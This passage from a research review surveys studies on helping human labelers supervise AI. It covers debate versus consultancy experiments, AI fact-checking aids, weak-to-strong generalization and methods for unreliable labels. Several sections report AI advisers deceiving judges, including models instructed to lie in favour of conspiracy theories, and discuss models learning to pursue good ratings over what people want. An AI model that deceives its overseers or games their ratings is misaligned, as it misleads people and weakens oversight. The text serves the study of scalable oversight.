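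The questions were about science fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges had not. Advisers could make any claim, but could prove it only with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Nineteen people took the roles of judge and adviser at different times, and twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

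Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges saw only 3.5% of a typical story during a debate, so they weren't simply reading it for themselves.

When GPT-4 was the adviser, debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. Human consultants who defended wrong answers deceived the judge 40% of the time.

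Judgments were better with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% compared with 78%) but worse in consultancy (74% compared with 80%). In the illustration of levels and slopes, an assistant that argues for whatever the labeler will accept makes labels worse as it improves. These results suggest that with an opponent, labels might instead get better as the assistant improves. But neither difference was statistically significant, and skill in arguing wasn't all that varied, since GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round.

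The judges' mistakes fit the same explanation. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often as consultants improve.

Some judges were much better than others. The better half were right in at least 90% of human debates, so choosing judges well might add to the benefit of debate. But the researchers didn't compare judges by education, and expertise in a subject would hardly have helped with invented stories. Judges also couldn't start with misconceptions about plots they had never heard of.

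### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether help can overcome misconceptions. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers looked for claims on which a wrong answer would seem plausible and existing beliefs might affect the answer. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and another was that people without symptoms play only a minor role in spreading the disease.

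Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then discussed the claim in writing for three rounds, with either one GPT-4o adviser or two that took opposite sides, and marked it again. The advisers could cite web sources, and the researchers supplied unreliable ones so that the false side would have something to cite. Judges knew only what the advisers told them about the sources. There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two, each lasting about 11 minutes.

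| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate, compared with their own first answers. The paper presents debate as helping mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy. About half of that lead comes from consultancy making mainstream judges do worse.

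The two groups also started out close, with mainstream judges only two points more accurate than skeptics before the debates and four points before the consultancies. On these claims, a developer would therefore have gained less by replacing skeptics with mainstream judges than by giving either group a debate. Expertise might still have helped. The study had no group of doctors or virologists, and a person can accept the scientific consensus on vaccines without knowing how well cloth masks work.

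Consultancy failed because people found it hard to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Judges ended up on the consultant's side about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% of the time when the consultant was wrong. These figures combine the paper's results for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued against it.

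People who hold a misconception are often sure of it, so judges' initial confidence is especially important here. Debate led judges who started with a wrong answer to the right one 61.5% of the time when their confidence was low, but only 33.3% of the time when it was above about 70%. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of these confident errors, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance. Debate had a clearer advantage in protecting correct answers. Judges abandoned 13.1% of confident correct answers after debate and 26.7% after consultancy.

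Part of debate's lead may come from how the study was organized. The researchers ran all the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their unaided accuracy was less than two points higher than in the consultancies, but they may have been better at using the advisers' arguments. No group reconsidered the claims without an adviser, so the seven-point gain may include some benefit from reconsidering alone.

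Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI models. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs.

A larger experiment supports the warning about single advisers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could shift beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also found the AI more informative and reported greater trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect, which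 gives some reason to hope that an opposing adviser can undo a misleading adviser's influence.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can mislead people without being told to. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared search engines with language models that explained whether a claim was true. When the explanations were wrong, the 80 crowdworkers relied on them too heavily. The researchers concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages.

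In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) worked out which parts of an AI fact-checker's output cause this problem. Their system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Judged against labels from high-quality human raters, the system was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the majority vote of crowdworkers was right on 80.6%.

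Crowdworkers still did better than the system on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, with 71.3% accuracy compared to its 60.5%. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either does alone.

The researchers then tested whether the system could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups and compared these groups with one that got no help.

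- With only the search results and quotations, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the system's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided people (64.0% and 61.5%).
- With the reasoning and verdicts as well, accuracy reached about 85% when the system was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly canceled out.
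- With two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, people did about as well as those without help.

The last result seems to contradict the other debate experiments, but these raters saw only one round, in which the advisers couldn't answer each other and the raters couldn't question them. The raters could also do their own research online, whereas the judges in the other experiments depended on the advisers for information.

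Jain and colleagues raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3% by using quotations and a majority vote for the difficult sentences. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual experienced crowdworkers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Combining their votes with the system's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. By then the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

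These crowdworkers had therefore gained from practice much of what they had earlier gained from the quotations. A specialist might gain just as little from the same help. The system may also have been too weak to help more skilled people, in which case a better one might have helped them.

### When the labeler repeats the model's errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar problem across a much wider range of tasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people answered factual questions. For others, they judged whether an AI model was being deceptive or whether its plan of action was unsafe. The researchers chose tasks on which models and people both make many mistakes.

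Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was most confident in, and left the rest to the person.

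| Help | Items | Unaided people | Aided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers, from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People who had Gemini's help corrected about 40% fewer of its errors, though a developer who looked only at average accuracy would probably still adopt the help. The missed errors matter for training because a label that repeats a model's mistake can only reinforce it. Asking several people also helps less, because they now make the same errors as the model and each other.

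Hiding which answer the model preferred didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of AI deception and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. The wrong answers evidently came with more convincing reasons. Gemini often left people with little to do; on questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself.

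The researchers warn that their comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the results. The assistants also had no web search, even on two sets of factual questions where the models could search when answering alone. That may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these sets. On a test about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

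People in some conditions took considerably longer, but the extra time didn't consistently make them more accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without a verdict, as in the DeepMind study, or asking for their own judgment before showing them any advice.

### How the aids do on the four tests

To pass the four tests described earlier, an aid must produce a gain that survives comparison with better-informed people, doesn't depend on experts, carries over to new subjects and holds as models get stronger. No aid has passed all four, largely because researchers haven't run the necessary comparisons.

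| Aid | Better-informed comparison group | Help from experts' work | Subjects | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own search (Resnick and colleagues) | Journalists, who always searched | Yes, through published articles | News | Not tested |
| Chat assistant (Bowman and colleagues) | None; best scorers excluded | None directly, but people saw the answer key after each question | Exam subjects and stories | One model |
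| Debate (Michael and colleagues) | None | None | Stories | GPT-4 and skilled people as debaters |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | None; groups differed in beliefs | Yes, through cited sources | COVID-19 | One model as debater |
| Quotations (Jain and colleagues) | None; same pool after practice | Yes, through web pages | Facts in chatbot answers | One system |
| Suggested answers or smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | None | None directly | Six areas | One model for each aid |

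The evidence on the first test is strongest for searching, since crowdworkers who searched could match a panel of professionals. But every journalist searched too, so the study can't show how much searching adds to a journalist's own knowledge. Searching does badly on the second test because it brings the labeler something that a reporter, doctor or scientist has already written, which the rules of sandwiching forbid. An assistant that finds quotations has the same problem. Both methods can correct the label on antibiotics and colds, but they can't settle a question that nobody has answered.

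Chat assistance and debate could in principle go further, because a person can look for contradictions in an argument without knowing the conclusion. Only the experiment with human and AI debaters provides evidence about how such help changes as the adviser improves, and that evidence is weak. None of the studies gave the same AI help to lay people and specialists, so they can't show whether the benefits of expertise and assistance add together, a possibility assumed in the illustration of levels and slopes.

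The specialists in *DeepFact* became much more accurate by auditing an AI agent's verdicts, so even people who know a subject well can gain a great deal from AI help. The experiment had no lay group, so it doesn't show whether the procedure can make up for a lack of expertise. Crowdworkers auditing the same verdicts might have become just as accurate, or they might have accepted the agent's mistakes along with its corrections, in which case the procedure would still depend on people who know the subject.

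## What models learn when some of their labels are wrong

Even labelers who have AI help will get some labels wrong. A model trained on those labels may copy the errors, but it may also be more accurate than its labels, because it has already learned a great deal from human writing. If it is, labelers don't have to be right about everything, and a modest improvement in their accuracy could help a lot.

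### The dispute over systematic errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. One of his reasons, quoted in the written dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of what raters will say therefore includes their errors, and a model that learns the ratings faithfully learns a distorted version of what people want. If 60% of labelers believe that antibiotics cure colds, the best guess is that the next labeler will say they do.

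One participant in the dialogue accepted that ratings would be wrong in places, but didn't see why a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The second replied that calling this "bias" suggests the data is roughly right, whereas ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. An approximation is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere. The second participant expected an AI to form a human-like concept of happiness even without labels, but thought training it on ratings would make it pursue good ratings instead.

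A common reply to Yudkowsky is that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit gets three of the 21 labels and every other digit gets two. Only 14% of the labels are right, but the network can still learn the correct digit because it is the most common label.

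A model can still learn the right answer when labeling errors are scattered. But if most labelers mistook a 7 for a 1, the network would learn to classify 7s as 1s, and more data would only make it more confident. Learning from preference labels with random flips also required most labels to be correct, and a popular misconception can make most of them wrong.

A better reply is that language models also learn from their pretraining text, which contains both the myth about antibiotics and many explanations of why it is false. Labels may therefore only need to show a model which kind of answer to give. To test this, researchers need labels whose errors follow a pattern.

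### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak AI model in place of human labelers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the result. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. "Performance gap recovered" is the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieves with the weak labels:

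(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

In an image-recognition test, the weak supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model scored 60.7% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels, so the weak labels gave it 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or about 58%. An even stronger model scored 64.2% with the weak labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it got only about 42% of its possible gain.

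The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
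| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the models are close | Training a chain of intermediate models, which helped larger students most |
| Predicting preference labels | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: roughly 10–20 points more |

The results were weakest for predicting preference labels, the task closest to RLHF. On that task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the human labels used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so the experiment couldn't have shown a student correcting a misconception that the labelers shared.

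The method that rewards confidence mixes the weak label with the student's own answer to form the training target. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually gets a weight of 75%. Suppose the weak model gives a 90% probability that antibiotics cure colds, and the student leans towards "false". The target becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 22.5%, which still favours "false". But if the student leans towards "true", the target is 97.5%. The method therefore helps when the student's answer is already correct, but it reinforces misconceptions that the student shares with the weak model.

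### When errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. In one experiment, they built weak supervisors whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, because each supervisor used only part of the information the student had. The student barely improved on its labels. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

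They then randomly flipped some of the labels from one of the reproducible supervisors. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had apparently filtered out the random errors and kept the ones that followed a pattern.

In the most extreme test, every question came with a sentence giving the weak model's answer and asking what the student thought, so copying that answer took no skill. On average, ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The method that rewards confidence recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%.

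These results matter because human misconceptions are probably easier for a language model to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, but this may not hold for human errors. The students had been trained on an enormous amount of text by people who hold popular misconceptions, but had never been trained to imitate small models. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve. Another is that pretraining text probably contained human-level answers to many of their tasks, which may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out. The image test avoided this problem because its students had never been trained on classification labels.

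Later work has mostly focused on which weak labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes checking whether the strong model can already answer the question. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful parts of a noisy dataset for training reward models in biology.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each of the several weak models supervising it. It typically gave the most weight to the best one, although it had no information about their accuracy. The method starts by training only on examples where the weak models agree. This filter would not remove errors that all the weak models share.

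*Trust Functions* notes that students trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. If the original model and the weak labels are both biased, combining them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can also produce very different students, so it matters which errors the student picks up. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors on that basis.

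### Training on easy questions

A developer can also avoid many wrong labels by leaving out questions that people find hard. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained open models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and the researchers measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

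They compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones. If a model scores 40% on hard questions with no training examples, 50% after training on hard examples and 48% after training on easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. In the main experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Ten examples in the prompt were often enough to achieve this.

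Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the researchers think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by encouraging it to give true answers whatever the difficulty. Trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the high-school questions did more than show the model the expected format.

Easy questions can even be the better choice for training. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to collect as an easy one. For the same money, training on easy examples gave better results on hard questions more often than not. Easy examples also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are plausible, since experts get more than a quarter of GPQA's questions wrong.

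This is the best argument for modestly improving label quality. A pharmacist could label only the questions that pharmacists can answer with near certainty, and the model might apply the same standard to questions that no pharmacist can answer. Hiring the pharmacist would still be a one-off fix to the labels, but in that case it would also affect how the model answers questions outside the labeled set. The labeled questions would have to be ones that labelers reliably get right, and some simple questions don't qualify. Many people wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, for example.

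The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples provided 74% of the benefit of college-level examples, and third-grade examples provided 57%. But when Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved only on average. On hard puzzles, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

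Every hard question in the study by Hase and colleagues had a known answer, which the models may have seen in pretraining. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. Their test of wrong labels also varied only the number of errors, not whether the errors followed a pattern, so it provides little evidence about misconceptions.

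### Repairing the examples instead of training on preferences

Most developers first train a model to imitate example answers and then train it on preference labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when both the examples and the labels are unreliable. In its experiments, small models wrote the example answers and made the comparisons used to train larger models. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and requests that included some unsafe ones.

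After imitating the flawed examples, the larger models were more accurate than the examples. But direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, then added little or nothing. The researchers think this happened because a model has to change a great deal to unlearn errors from the examples, but large changes based on unreliable comparisons also teach it to exploit the mistakes in those comparisons. Developers can limit how much the model changes, but this prevents most of the correction along with some of the damage. With perfectly reliable comparisons, the same training did improve the model.

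Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to repair the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the other half, where it can't repeat mistakes it has memorized.
3. Ask the labeler to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the examples with new answers that the labeler preferred, and repeat.

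Finally, the researchers trained a fresh model on the repaired examples. It did better than preference training in all four combinations of task and model size they tried. Performance fell when they replaced examples without asking the labeler for a comparison, so the labeler's judgment was necessary even though it was unreliable.

They then repeated the experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Repairing the examples worked better again. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning term "random forest", described a forest in nature. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation over this one.

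This kind of repair fails when most labelers believe the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues explain that their method improves the examples as long as labelers choose the better answer more than half the time. If 60% of them believe that antibiotics cure colds, the method is more likely to replace a correct example than a false one. Splitting the data doesn't help either if both halves contain the same kind of myth, because each model can learn the myth from one half and add it to the other half.

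The human experiment mostly tested the effects of time pressure. The researchers note that rushing may not produce the same errors people make when a task is too hard for them, and that comparing these answers seemed fairly easy even in a hurry. They didn't test preference training with a separate reward model, so their negative result may not apply to every form of RLHF.

### Accounting for what each labeler knows

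Some methods leave the labels alone and change how much the model learns from each one. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a labeler's choice is likely to match what that person values. Someone who can't check a medical claim may pick the longer answer despite caring more about accuracy. The adjusted formula treats that choice as weaker evidence. In a setting where labelers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models put more weight on factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

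Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each labeler's reliability while the model is training. Their method applies to questions with a fixed set of K answers. If the model gives an answer the probability P, and the labeler's reliability is r, the predicted chance that the labeler chooses that answer is

r × P + (1 − r) / K

With four options, if a model gives an answer an 80% probability, the predicted chance that a labeler with a reliability of 0.9 chooses it is 74.5%. For a labeler with a reliability of zero, the predicted chance is 25% for every answer, so the model learns nothing from that labeler. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together, and a labeler whose answers keep conflicting with the model's predictions loses influence. Unlike the Dawid–Skene method, this works even if each item has only one label.

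REALM helps most when labelers differ widely in accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues took labels for personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers in a large pool. With one label per comment, REALM raised a model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. The gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary workforce, whose accuracy would vary less. On a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

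It can also help when only a minority of labelers are reliable. In one simulation, one labeler out of ten was right 90% of the time and the other nine only 10%. On four-option questions, the correct answer then received about 18% of the labels and each wrong answer about 27%, so the condition from the digit example no longer held. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 20.9%, worse than guessing. Because REALM kept track of who gave each label, its model scored 53.2%, not far below the 59.6% it could reach with correct labels.

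The researchers also simulated systematic errors, in which a labeler who is wrong always moves a fixed number of places along the list of options. REALM's average advantage over ordinary training fell from 17.3 to 4.8 points for the largest model when only one of three labelers was reliable. The average hides a large difference between datasets:

| Dataset | Options | REALM's gain, random errors | REALM's gain, systematic errors |
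|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 50.2 points | 2.1 points |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 3 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| ARC (school science) | 4 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 5 | 10.1 | 10.5 |

Much of the drop may come from the simulation's design. Counting starts over after the last option, so a labeler who moves three places on a three-option question lands back on the correct answer. As the paper describes the rule, one of the three labelers would never be wrong on PubMedQA, and at least one would never be wrong on PIQA. That would explain why ordinary training on PIQA scored 75.6% with systematic errors, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels, which left REALM little to improve. REALM did worse than ordinary training in ten of 162 comparisons. Seven of those involved PubMedQA with systematic errors, though Ghiasvand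 and colleagues attribute these to the dataset's small size.

The simulations also gave each labeler a different systematic error, so they don't show what happens when most labelers share a misconception. In that case, REALM could underrate a well-informed minority, as the Dawid–Skene method does, although a model that already knows enough might prevent this.

Preference labels could be harder still, because they offer only two options. On PIQA, one labeler was right 90% of the time, but REALM estimated that labeler's reliability at 0.28. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 780 million parameters.

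### Which corrections reach new questions

A corrected label should have the widest effect when it brings out something the model already knows. If labels consistently favor the explanation that antibiotics don't act on viruses, the model may learn to prefer medical evidence to popular belief. It could then reject a myth about flu that no labeler has judged. The results on easy questions support this, as does the earlier finding that asking for accuracy helped Claude 2's reward model reject misconceptions.

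Other corrections probably won't generalize much because the model has nothing to connect them to. If a specialist knows from an unpublished trial that two drugs interact, the specialist's label can teach the model about those two drugs but gives it little help with any others.

The effect of accurate labels in one subject also depends on the labels in other subjects. Suppose pharmacists label the medical questions and crowdworkers label everything else. The labels then follow a simple pattern, matching the evidence in medicine and popular belief in law and history. A capable model can learn that pattern, in which case the pharmacists' labels won't improve its answers about legal myths. Burns and colleagues' experiments with easily copied errors suggest that this is a real risk. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to spread specialists' labels across many subjects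 than to perfect the labels in one.

None of these studies tested this with human misconceptions. Researchers could train a model on correct labels for half of TruthfulQA's categories and popular misconceptions for the other half, then ask it new questions from both. If it answered truthfully in the mislabeled half, a few specialists could improve a model's answers far outside their own fields. If it repeated the misconceptions there, a developer would need specialists in every subject.
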